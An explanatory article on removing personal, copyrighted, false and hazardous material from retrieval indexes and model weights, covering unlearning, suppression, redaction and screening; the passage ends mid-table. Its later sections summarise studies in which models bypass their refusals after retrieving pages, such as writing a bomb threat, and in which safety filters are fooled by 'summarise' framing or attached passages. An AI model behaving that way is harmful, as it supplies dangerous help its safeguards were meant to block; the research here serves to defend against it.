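# Removing hazardous or contested knowledge from retrieval indexes and from model weights

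## Where a deployed model's information is held

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots and search assistants built on these models draw on two stores of information. One is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The other is a retrieval index, a searchable store of documents from which the system fetches passages when it answers. Knowledge removal means that the operator, whoever runs the deployed system, takes chosen material out of either store or at least keeps it out of the answers.

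Removal requests concern four kinds of material: personal, copyrighted, false or disputed, and hazardous. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of personal, copyrighted and hazardous material: a person's phone number, a copyrighted picture of Spiderman, and a scientific paper on designing novel viruses. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gives an example of false material. A member of Cao and Yang's laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who used it to look up the television show *Jeopardy!* Google Now, an app that recommended news based on a user's searches, kept sending the laptop's owner news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history, because deleting the record did not remove the false conclusion the software had drawn from it.

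Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts the motives for removal into two groups. The first is revoking access to private or copyrighted data, where the people asking may have a legal right to removal and want proof of it. The second is correcting a model by removing stale, toxic or dangerous knowledge, where imperfect removal is often good enough. Hazardous knowledge fits the second group badly, because a failure rate that is acceptable for rude language could be unacceptable for virus design.

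### Weights

A model's weights start as arbitrary numbers. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, measures how far its prediction was from the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Each document makes tiny changes to a great many weights, and all the other documents change those same weights too. A well-known fact also appears in many documents. Liu gives the example "Biden is the US president", which appeared in the news articles, books and casual messages used to train models of the time.

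*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) investigates where a large language model holds a single fact. Such models consist of a stack of layers, each a block of weights that transforms the output of the layer below. The researchers gave a model the words "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which it completes with "German". They then ran the sentence again, but at chosen layers they overwrote the model's internal representation of Merkel with the one from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the model could do without those layers. If it changed to "English", they had overwritten something necessary.

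They repeated this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have 32 and 36 layers. Recalling a fact took about six layers on average in Llama and eight in Qwen, often with gaps between them. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, could produce the same answer. Their search was not exhaustive, so there may well be more of these backup routes. They could not establish whether a model uses the backup routes in normal operation or only when a researcher has blocked the main one. In either case, disabling the main route to remove a fact may leave another one open.

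*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that engineers can change a fact in a model by editing weights in a different place from where the standard methods locate it, and that those methods did not indicate which layer would be best to edit.

Bogen and colleagues insist that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting it from a database. Before training, an engineer can find and remove unwanted documents from the training data. Afterwards, the only sure way to remove their influence is to train a new model without them, which is very expensive. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that it is hard to trace a given answer back to its source document, because weights hold knowledge only implicitly.

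Some facts are probably harder to remove from a model than others. Liu's intuition is that car accidents in Palo Alto should be easier to remove than the name of a president, and the name of a president easier than the fact that the sun rises every day, because more of the model's other knowledge depends on the basic facts.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

An index stores information as passages of text. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching passages from an index and placing them in the model's input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name, connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia, and showed that replacing the index updated the system's knowledge.

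OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval* describes a typical retrieval system. When a developer adds a file, the software splits it into passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each overlapping the previous one by 400. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning (256 numbers by default in OpenAI's file-search tool). The software stores the embeddings in the index before any user asks a question.

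Because passages overlap, removing a sentence usually means dealing with at least two entries in the index. When passages are 800 tokens long and a new one starts every 400 tokens, nearly every sentence in a long file appears in two passages, each with its own embedding.

When a question arrives, the system turns it into an embedding too and looks for passages whose embeddings point in a similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths. OpenAI's worked example uses the question "When did we go to the moon?" The passage "The first lunar landing occurred in July of 1969" scores 65%, although the only word it shares with the question is "the". A sentence about Neil Armstrong scores 43%. "When I ate the moon cake, it was delicious" shares the most words with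 the question but scores lowest, at 28%. Search by meaning is useful because it finds relevant passages even when their wording differs from the question's, but this also means that a paraphrase of a removed passage remains as easy to find as the original was.

The system then places the best passages in the context, the text a model receives for one answer. The model writes its reply from both the question and the passages.

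A little notation shows how the two stores combine. A plain language model gives P_θ(y | x), the probability of answer y to question x under weights θ. Retrieval, as *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) sets out, makes the answer depend on a retrieved passage d as well. Averaging over the passages that the search might return gives:

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · P_θ(y | x, d)

The search provides P(d | x) and the model provides P_θ. Real systems usually put several passages in the context at once, but the search and the model have the same roles. Deleting a passage removes its term from the sum and shifts its probability to the remaining passages, but leaves the weights θ unchanged.

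### One question with retrieval on and off

In the moon question, when retrieval is on, the passage about July 1969 goes into the context and the model answers from it. When retrieval is off, the model receives only the question, but a current model will still give the right year because the date appears many times in its training text. Answering from the weights alone is called parametric recall. If an operator deleted every passage about the moon landing from the index, the system could still give the landing's date.

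In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) tested both routes on the same questions about well-known people and places, using a compressed Llama 3.1 8B and 147 runs per condition. The model was right 83.7% of the time with no passages, and 77.6% of the time with retrieved passages and an instruction to answer only from them. When given three true but irrelevant passages under the same instruction, it declined to answer in every run.

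The zero indicates that the instruction kept the model from falling back on its weights, so the 77.6% must have come from the passages. The 83.7% came from the weights. Most of the answers were therefore available from both the passages and the weights.

Asked "What team did Kaepernick play for?", the model replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them, because the search had failed to find the right one. A tester who saw only the second reply would conclude that the system did not have the answer. The test covered one small model and 37 distinct questions, and the run without passages necessarily used a different instruction, so the six-point gap deserves little weight. These limitations are less likely to explain the zero.

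Many systems have no such strict instruction, so either the retrieved passages or the weights may determine the answer, which looks the same in both cases. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) calls the choice between them arbitration. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models checking factual claims often follow the passages when these contradict the weights, but they rely more on the weights for common-sense questions, where conflicts are fewer.

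### Deletion, suppression and unlearning

Suppose an operator wants a system to stop telling people that Marie Curie discovered radium. (Nobody does, which makes it a convenient example.)

The operator could delete her biography from the index. Deletion acts on stored records, and any copy it misses stays in the system. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish deleting a source record from deleting material derived from it, such as index entries and cached answers. They point out that neither operation by itself shows that the information no longer has an effect. Some databases use soft deletion, which leaves the record in place and only marks it so that searches skip it.

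Alternatively, the operator could add an output filter that blocks any reply connecting Curie with radium. This is suppression, in which the system still holds the information but no longer gives it out. Suppression can even require the system to keep the information. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to recognise Spiderman.

The operator could instead try unlearning, which means changing the weights so that the model no longer holds the fact. Exact unlearning gives a result with the same distribution as retraining without the removed data, while approximate unlearning tries to imitate that result with less computation. The term "machine unlearning" goes back to Cao and Yang, who were writing soon after the European Union's highest court had established a "right to be forgotten" in search results. They wanted models to drop a training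 example without retraining, and for one malware detector they cut the time from over a day to under a second. They did this by making the model depend on a small number of sums, from which they could subtract the unwanted example. Language models have no such sums, and Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge that the early methods generally stop working at the scale of modern models.

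Suppression and unlearning are easy to confuse because an operator can also suppress a fact by changing the weights. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef et al., 2026) studies two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, which alter selected weights to replace one fact with another. For example, an edited model completes "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". Judging by its answers, the edited model appears to have lost the old fact. In five of the six combinations of model and method tested, it preferred the original answer less than 2% of the time.

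They then trained a mask, a fixed pattern that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer to zero, depending on the model and method. They applied it to edits not used to train it, and in 68% to 82% of cases the true fact again ranked above the false one. Since the mask contained nothing about those facts, they must have remained in the model after the edits. The edits worked by producing an amplified signal that drowned out the original in later layers.

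The result does not show that every unlearning method fails, because ROME and MEMIT are tools for replacing facts and the models had at most 7 billion weights. It does show that when a model stops giving an answer after its weights are changed, the weights may still hold the information.

The opposite mistake is to expect too much of a true removal. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without any document containing a certain phone number. It might still generate that number, because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. An operator who has promised that something will never appear in the output may need suppression even after a perfect removal.

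### Reliability, verifiability and reversibility

Comparing a removal from an index with a removal from the weights takes three criteria.

Reliability is how consistently the removal keeps the system from supplying the material. One direct question is a poor test of it, as the Kaepernick case shows. The material should remain unavailable when users rephrase the question, when the other layer could supply it, and after the operator next updates the system. A reliable removal also leaves everything else intact. Bogen and colleagues note that an operator can, in a sense, always make unlearning effective by removing so much that the model becomes useless.

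Verifiability is how well someone other than the operator can check that the removal happened. Cao and Yang proposed judging systems by how completely and how quickly they forget, and assumed that users would trust service providers to comply because providers have strong incentives to. That may have seemed reasonable for a search history, but a novelist in a dispute with an AI company, or a government worried about virus design, will want evidence.

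A removal is reversible if anyone can undo it, and whether that is desirable depends on the material. An operator who has taken down an accurate news article because of a false complaint needs to be able to restore it, which is simple with an index as long as somebody has kept a copy. For the virus paper, reversibility is a defect, because someone other than the operator may undo the removal. Holmov and colleagues restored facts that an edit had apparently replaced, and further training can sometimes bring back removed knowledge, an effect known as relearning.

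## Deciding what to remove and finding every copy

A removal request is usually a sentence long. It might ask to delete an old address, stop a chatbot from reciting the requester's song, or ensure that a model cannot help design a virus. Before acting on it, an engineer has to determine exactly what to remove and where it might be.

### From a request to a specification

Xu and colleagues write a request r as seven items:

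r = (T, a, g, ρ, B, τ, H)

T is the target and g is its granularity, such as one record or a whole subject. The authority a is the person or rule that approves the removal. The regime ρ is whether the request stands alone or belongs to a batch or a continuing stream. The boundary B is every component and copy that the removal must reach. The policy τ covers what the operator may keep and what may later return, and the horizon H is how long the removal must last.

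Choosing what to remove needs the most care. A novelist might want to remove a pirated file (a record), the name of her home town (a fact), or the text of her novel (a work). A government might want to remove a model's knowledge of a whole topic, such as virology, or only its ability to design a virus. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* places such targets on a spectrum from observed information, which appears literally in the training data, through latent information, which a model can deduce from that data, to higher-order concepts such as skills. An operator can find a sentence from a novel by searching the data, but can't find the ability to design a virus this way because no single document contains it.

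A specification also has to protect what should stay. Xu and colleagues point out that having to remove one person's address does not justify removing all knowledge of the place where she lived.

Different parties may request, approve and carry out a removal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, explain why approval matters when requesters supply their own examples of what a model should forget. Those examples may include other people's data, or text designed to plant a hidden fault in the model. They also tend to contain the secret the requester wants removed, so submitting them creates another copy of it.

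An operator may not control everything inside the boundary. A company that rents a model from a supplier can edit its own index but not the model's weights. If the request covers the weights, that part of the request remains unmet, and under Xu and colleagues' rules the company cannot turn a failure into a pass by excluding the weights.

### What a removal must cover

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the state that a removal has to deal with, which they call its closure. Without the time subscripts, it is:

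Cl(r) = Seed(T; B) ∪ Desc(Seed(T; B); B) ∪ Restore(T; B)

The symbol ∪ means "together with". Seed is all items inside the boundary that contain the target. Desc is everything derived from those items, including copies of copies. Restore is anything that could bring back the target or its derived copies.

In their example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary, and from there into a cached answer. The record is the seed, and the summary and cached answer are its descendants. If an operator deletes only the record, the system still gives out the address. Clearing the cache as well helps only until the next question about the address, which refills the cache from the summary. A database snapshot from before the deletion could restore all three.

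The formula specifies what the operator must find, but it does not find it. That takes provenance, a record of which items the system made from which others. (With a list of the routes in hand, an auditor can also report what share of them anyone has tested.)

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, measured what happens when an operator deletes a message but leaves the copies derived from it. They gave an AI assistant a secret code, let the memory software build a summary, deleted the original message and then asked for the code. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revealed it in 68% of 200 cases, and in 64% of another 200. The assistant never produced the code in matching runs where it had not received it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded sources included the deleted message, the rate fell to zero.

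Their summaries joined the messages together, so the code unsurprisingly survived in them. In a more worrying second experiment, the memory held only the code's three parts, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search for the full code would have found nothing to delete. Closure reduced this to zero too, but the benchmark had complete provenance, which many real systems lack.

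According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, deleting a record typically changes only one representation of it and leaves derived copies in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion as removing both the matching content and every later message derived from it.

### An inventory of copies

The table below extends Xu and colleagues' list of locations with the logs, outside copies and backups that they discuss separately.

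| Place | What may remain there | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | The original, older versions, duplicates under other names | Delete, redact or restrict access |
| Passages | Overlapping passages that share the target sentence | Delete, then split the remaining text again |
| Embeddings | Vectors computed from those passages | Delete or recompute |
| Index | Search entries and replicas on other servers | Rebuild and synchronise |
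| Summaries and profiles | Reworded versions of the target | Delete, or rebuild from the remaining sources |
| Context and memory | Saved conversations, standing prompts, results from tools | Remove and regenerate |
| Caches | Stored answers and retrieved passages | Flush |
| Logs and training queues | Quotations in query logs, text awaiting the next training run | Delete before anyone trains on it |
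| Outside copies | Files, emails, other companies' records | Notify the owners and list what remains unconfirmed |
| Weights | Anything the model learned from these places or from the public web | Unlearn, retrain or suppress |
| Backups | Snapshots of any of the above | Delete, or repeat the removal after a restore |

One document can fall under most of these rows. *Lightfoot* (2026) describes a search system that links the names in its documents into a graph. To handle an erasure request, the system deletes the document's cached extractions (the names and descriptions the software took from it), clears passages and name embeddings from working memory, removes the lines in query logs that cite the document, and invalidates any topic summary that covered the document. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) identifies aliases and paraphrased entries as ways a deleted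 fact can remain available.

### When the surviving records imply the answer

Some facts can be inferred from other documents even after every copy is deleted. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an assistant to forget that her company hired a firm belonging to the chief financial officer's wife. The message that says so is easy to delete, but the assistant may still be able to work out the fact from a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, a note about a dinner that names the owner's spouse, and a staff list that gives the spouse's job.

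A deletion X hides such a secret only if it meets two conditions:

D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every sufficient set S

D is the set of messages that state the secret. A sufficient set is a group of other messages that together imply the secret, but would not if any one of them were removed. The deletion therefore has to include every message in D and at least one message from each sufficient set.

Zhang and colleagues planted 456 secrets in fifteen long fictional conversations and tested five memory designs with four models. After they deleted the direct statements of the secrets and everything derived from them, the assistants gave many fewer correct answers. In the design that searches individual messages, correct answers fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But when the researchers gave the same models the relevant surviving records, the models recovered 85–99% of the secrets across all five designs.

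They then tried a clean-up in which the software retrieved the twenty messages closest to the deletion request and a language model chose ten of them to delete. The models could still recover 39–76% of the secrets. Three well-chosen deletions would have been enough on average, but the twenty candidates contained only about half of the evidence. This kind of search can miss a relevant note about a dinner when the request is about a contractor, because the two texts are not very similar.

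Every secret in this test had a trail because the researchers wrote one, so the percentages don't indicate how often real secrets leave trails. The test is also severe because it gives the model exactly the right records. Still, the wording of the request matters, since "make sure nobody can work this out" is a much bigger job than "delete that message". Xu and colleagues include independent facts that merely correlate with the target in the removal only if the request covers them.

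### Choosing a forget set for the weights

Unlearning starts from a forget set, the examples that specify what the model should lose, and usually a retain set of what it should keep. Choosing these examples is harder than searching an index, because the people making the request rarely know what the model was trained on. They may leave out things it memorised and list things it never learned, which *Confess What You Know* (2026) calls forget-set misalignment. Even a complete list of the relevant training documents might not be enough. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that an ideal forget set also contains paraphrases and logical consequences, which may not appear in the training data.

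One solution, from Li and colleagues, is to question the model repeatedly, starting with only a person's name, and turn the names and events that recur into a forget set. They tested this on eight famous people with an older model, Llama 2 7B. With one common update method, the score for recalling facts about the target fell from 0.68 to 0.33, slightly lower than with the better of two forget sets built from Wikipedia. The score for related facts that should have stayed also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. In a separate test on fictional authors, the questioning missed details such as gender and parents' occupations.

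The alternative is to search the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. The lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Across the corpora searched, the song's words appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. Matching text can also be older than the work. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched seven-word sequences in a corpus older than the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

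For each of six models, the researchers picked 50 works that the model could partly reproduce and tried to suppress them. They counted a passage as reproducible if, given 100 characters, the model assigned a probability of at least one in a thousand to the exact next 100. They built forget sets by keyword search and by exact matching, and for comparison used the test passages themselves as a third. The table gives the average drop in reproducible passages after unlearning with SimNPO, a method that makes the text in the forget set less probable.

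| Source of the forget set | Requested works | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search, later-stage training text | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matching, later-stage training text | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

On average, the searches suppressed songs and books that nobody had complained about slightly more than those that had drawn complaints. Using the test passages nearly eliminated the requested text, but it also removed most of the other works and lowered scores on general ability tests by an average of 5.5 percentage points.

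The update method mattered as well as the quality of the search. With the same forget sets from the pretraining text, UNDIAL suppressed 98.2% of the requested passages on three models, compared with 10.5% for SimNPO, but it also suppressed 83.5% of the other passages. An operator might be happy for a model to stop reciting lyrics altogether, but that is a different request and needs its own approval. The searched text came from the Olmo models' training data and was only a stand-in for the other four models' data, so a company searching its own data might do better.

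### Removing the facts behind a fact

A model can also derive a removed fact from facts it retains. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Harry Potter. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still contain the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both.

Their method, DUMIC, searches the model for chains of facts that support the target. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain it has found, it picks the one with the lowest total confidence from the model. In the Weasley example, forgetting that Arthur is Ron's father breaks one chain, but the model must also forget a fact in the chain through Molly.

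They tested 100 facts from the Harry Potter books on each of two models, choosing the facts with the most supporting chains. The table gives results for one of their five update methods, which also trains on a retain set. "Chains broken" is a score based on how far the model's confidence in the supporting facts fell, where 1 means completely broken. "Nearby facts" is the share of answers about related facts that stayed the same.

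| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby facts | Gemma 4 31B: chains broken | Gemma 4 31B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Target and cheapest cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The cut looks like a good trade-off on Qwen and a mediocre one on Gemma. It also gets harder as the number of targets grows. On Qwen, the average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. The score measures whether the model still holds the supporting facts, so a high score partly just confirms that the method removed what it was designed to remove. It doesn't measure whether a persistent user could get the model to name Ginny's brother.

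Removing supporting facts, such as who Ron's father is, also goes beyond what anyone requested. With real people, those facts may be public, useful or about somebody else, so whoever approves the request should know that they will be removed too.

### Choosing the layer

If the index contains the target, the operator should delete it there, along with its derived copies, and decide separately whether the weights also need to change.

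Removing a document from the index is enough if it is private and never entered any training data, or if the request concerns only access to it, as when a newspaper ends a licence. Otherwise, material that was public before the model was trained needs to be removed from both the index and the weights, unless a test with retrieval switched off gives good reason to think the model never learned it. Removing an ability requires changing the weights, and also the index if it holds instructions. Changing only the weights is enough when no index holds the material.

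If the operator cannot change the weights, or cannot do so without damaging far more than the request covers, the specification should list the weights as unfinished and the operator should suppress the output in the meantime.

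## Taking down, redacting and screening material in an index

Suppose a company's AI assistant searches an index of internal documents. One document, a report on a workplace accident, names the injured employee and describes her injuries, and she asks the company to remove it. The index's operator can choose among five procedures, ranging from blocking the report, which takes a minute, to rebuilding the entire index.

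### From blocking to rebuilding

The mildest option is to block the report at query time. The operator adds the report's identifier to a list, and the search software drops any listed passage before it reaches the model. A block works at once and is easy to lift, but it leaves every copy in storage. Unless the block also covers the cache, the system may still send out a cached answer that quotes the report. Blocking suits a complaint that nobody has assessed yet, and it is a sensible first step in a permanent deletion. Demir (2026), in *Your AI System Needs a Deletion Path*, advises engineers to stop serving the content first and then clean up each store, retrying whatever fails.

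Restricting the report by user permission means labelling each passage with the people who may retrieve it, so the safety officer can still find the report but the sales team can't. This is the right choice when some people have a legitimate need for the material, as with personnel files, or virology papers at a vaccine company. All the data stays where it was. The restriction fails if the system stores an answer it wrote for the safety officer in a shared cache and later gives it to someone in sales.

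Redaction suits a document that is useful apart from a few details, such as a report that includes a person's name and medical information. The operator replaces those details with a marker, splits the edited text into passages again and computes new embeddings, because the old ones came from the full text. If the operator edits only the indexed passages, the original file still contains the details, and the software will put them back in the index the next time it processes that file.

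Deletion removes the report and its derived copies. If the copies are encrypted, destroying the key can make them unreadable without anyone having to find each one. Backups remain until they expire, and deletion doesn't affect files that people have already downloaded or anything a model has learned from the report. Deletion is the usual choice for valid erasure requests and for hazardous material that no user should have. Demir warns that a background job, such as text extraction, may recreate the search records after the user has removed the document.

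Rebuilding means discarding the whole index and making a new one from the remaining source documents. It removes soft-deleted entries and entries whose origin nobody recorded, but it is slow and expensive because the software has to recompute the embedding for every passage. The new index will also include any unwanted material still in the source collection, such as a second copy of the accident report in another folder. A rebuild is therefore a poor substitute for a deletion, but it makes sense after one if the operator can't trace all the derived entries.

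### What a redacted passage still gives away

If a redacted report reads "On 3 March [name], the night-shift electrician at the Leeds depot, fell from a ladder" and the depot has only one night-shift electrician, removing her name does little to hide her identity. The marker that replaces a name can also reveal information. If software replaces her name with "Employee 7" in every document, a reader can collect everything about Employee 7 until some detail identifies her. Using a different marker each time prevents this but makes the documents harder to follow.

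A model can also fill in redacted text from its weights. Given "In 1898 Marie Curie discovered polonium and [redacted]", most models will supply "radium". A model is less likely to restore the redacted parts of the accident report if the report never entered any training data.

Other documents may also imply the missing detail, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of the contractor. A user can ask for the clues one at a time, in questions that each look harmless. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls the result mosaic disclosure. It describes two systems: SD-RAG, which sanitises passages after the search finds them, and SEAL-Tag, which tracks the evidence released over a series of queries to limit what a user can piece together. Tracking each user separately would presumably not stop two users from combining their answers.

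The operator has to redact the details that point to a secret as well as the secret itself. If only a few sentences would remain, deleting the whole document is simpler.

### Open-web search

All this assumes that the operator owns the collection. An assistant that searches the open web uses other people's pages, and its operator controls only its own index, ranking and blocklist. The operator can remove a page from the index, rank it lower or block the assistant from fetching it. The page stays online, where other search engines can find it, unless the publisher or host takes it down, perhaps after a legal notice.

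Each of these controls has a gap. Lowering a page's rank hides it from vague queries but not from queries that include its title. Blocking one address leaves the same text available at others. Removing a page from the index doesn't stop the system from opening it when a user pastes its link into the chat, so the blocklist has to cover the tool that opens links as well as the search. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) studies this use of pasted links. An operator who buys search results from another company can't edit the index and can only filter the results.

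### How removed material returns

A deleted document can re-enter an index without anyone intending it, by four main routes.

Exact copies of deleted documents are the easiest to keep out of the index. The software computes a hash of each deleted document, a short code that is always the same for identical text, and rejects any new document with the same hash. Changing a single comma changes the hash, so catching near-duplicates requires comparing word sequences.

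Paraphrases share few word sequences with the original. The software can look for them by comparing the embedding of each new passage with those of the deleted passages and sending close matches to a reviewer. The similarity threshold is hard to set because a loose one also flags accident reports, while a strict one misses loosely worded paraphrases.

To screen translations, the operator can use a multilingual embedding model, which gives similar numbers to a sentence and its translation, or translate every new document into one language before checking it. Relying on the language model to refuse dangerous requests in other languages would be unwise. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, 2026) gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a page that would help fulfill it. The models opened the page for 46.9% of requests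 in English and 67.4% of requests in six other languages. Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers, so the language of the request seems to matter more than the language of the page.

A crawler that revisits a website will find the original page again, and if the operator has kept no record of removing it from the index, the software cannot recognise it as unwanted. To prevent this, the operator can keep a tombstone, a small record of the deletion that the software checks before adding anything. Restoring a backup also brings back deleted material, so Demir proposes reapplying all recorded deletions before the restored system serves users.

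These defences conflict with erasure. To recognise a paraphrase of the accident report, the operator has to keep the report's embedding, which is a derived copy of what it promised to erase. A hash reveals much less but matches only exact copies. The operator can keep a reference copy of hazardous material under tight access controls, but for an erasure request it may have to keep only a hash and an address, and accept that some paraphrases will get through.

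### Screening for hazardous material

The employee knew which document she wanted removed, but with hazardous material there may be no complaint, so the operator has to look for it. Search software does not do this by itself. *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025) tested search models on a collection of harmful and harmless passages and reported that five of them returned harmful passages for over 90% of malicious queries.

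An operator can screen documents when they enter the index or when a search returns them. Screening on entry happens once per document, which leaves time for a slow classifier and a human reviewer, but the operator has to judge each document without knowing what users will ask. Screening search results covers only a handful of passages and can take the question into account, but it has to run quickly on every query.

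O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a two-stage screen for biological hazards in training data, and the same design could screen documents entering an index. A keyword search, which took little compute, let through any document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, which was over 90% of them. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, then checked the rest. In the final stage of training, keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents, and keywords plus the classifier removed 4.96%. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much. That is easier to accept in training data than in an index, where a user may be looking for a paper that the screen removed.

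Because hazardous passages are rare, it is hard to screen them out without also losing harmless ones. Suppose an index has 10 million passages, 1,000 of them hazardous, and a screen catches 99% of the hazardous passages but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 990 hazardous passages and about 50,000 harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| In the index | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
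| Removed | 990 | 49,995 |
| Kept | 10 | 9,949,005 |

Only about 2% of the removed passages are hazardous. The 50,000 harmless passages lost are a small share of the 10 million, but the losses will not be spread evenly and will probably fall on subjects close to the hazard, such as vaccines and hospital hygiene. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged passage would need about 850 hours. Ten hazardous passages also remain in the index, and one may be enough for a determined user.

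*SeCon-RAG* (2025) defends against planted documents by removing a document only if two different filters both flag it, and the same rule could reduce the losses here. If two filters each had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, together they would remove 980 hazardous passages and about 250 harmless ones, and the review would take about 20 hours. They would also miss 20 hazardous passages instead of 10. In practice, both filters are likely to wrongly flag the same vaccine papers, so the number of harmless passages removed would be between 250 and 50,000.

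Catching 99% is also optimistic. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on web pages about harmful acts. It flagged only 39.4% of the pages that gave direct help. When they paired each page with a harmful request, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But when they replaced the request with a neutral instruction to summarise the page, it flagged only 35.0%. Its classifications depended mainly on the request, so a user who asked for a summary would get most of the pages.

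Retrieved passages can make a filter misjudge a request. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, ran five filter models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. One passage was enough to cause most of these changes. An operator can avoid this problem by running the filter on the question before attaching any passages.

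### Whether retrieval makes models less safe

Screening matters partly because models do not reliably refuse to misuse what they retrieve. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested five small models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search, using two sets of prompts about social bias and two about harmful acts. On one of the harm sets, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with web search. GPT-4o-mini refused 96%, 85% and 89%. When Qwen was instructed to consider ethics before searching and answering, its refusal rate rose to 84% with Wikipedia and 77% with web search.

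In further tests on a Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline, and more accurate searches did not make it worse. On 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to safety. Yu and colleagues also claim that models with retrieval often behave less safely than versions whose refusals were deliberately removed. Their tables support this mainly for bias. On the harm sets, a model with retrieval scored lower on safety than its version with refusals removed in only one of eight comparisons, by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale.

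Retrieval can make a model's answers less safe even when the retrieved passages are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, using an index of Wikipedia paragraphs. With retrieval, the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were unsafe rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, although 94.7% of the sets of passages it received contained no harmful answer. More than four fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe passages. Models sometimes misused harmless information, for instance by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. They also sometimes added dangerous details from their own weights, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

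Nawal and colleagues found that even pages warning against a harmful act can make models' answers more harmful. They collected 1,405 real web pages about 320 harmful acts and asked eight open models to open a page and use it to carry out the harmful request. The share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with one. On a scale from 1 to 5, average harm was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with pages that helped, 2.25 with pages that argued against the act, and 1.72 with pages on unrelated topics. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after opening a page of evacuation instructions for fire wardens. A sensible screen would keep that page in the index. Masking the words specific to the topic restored refusals, but it would also make the page useless to a fire warden.

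Removing dangerous documents has some value. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows the percentage each model answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Answer in the documents | Same topic, answer absent | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
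| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

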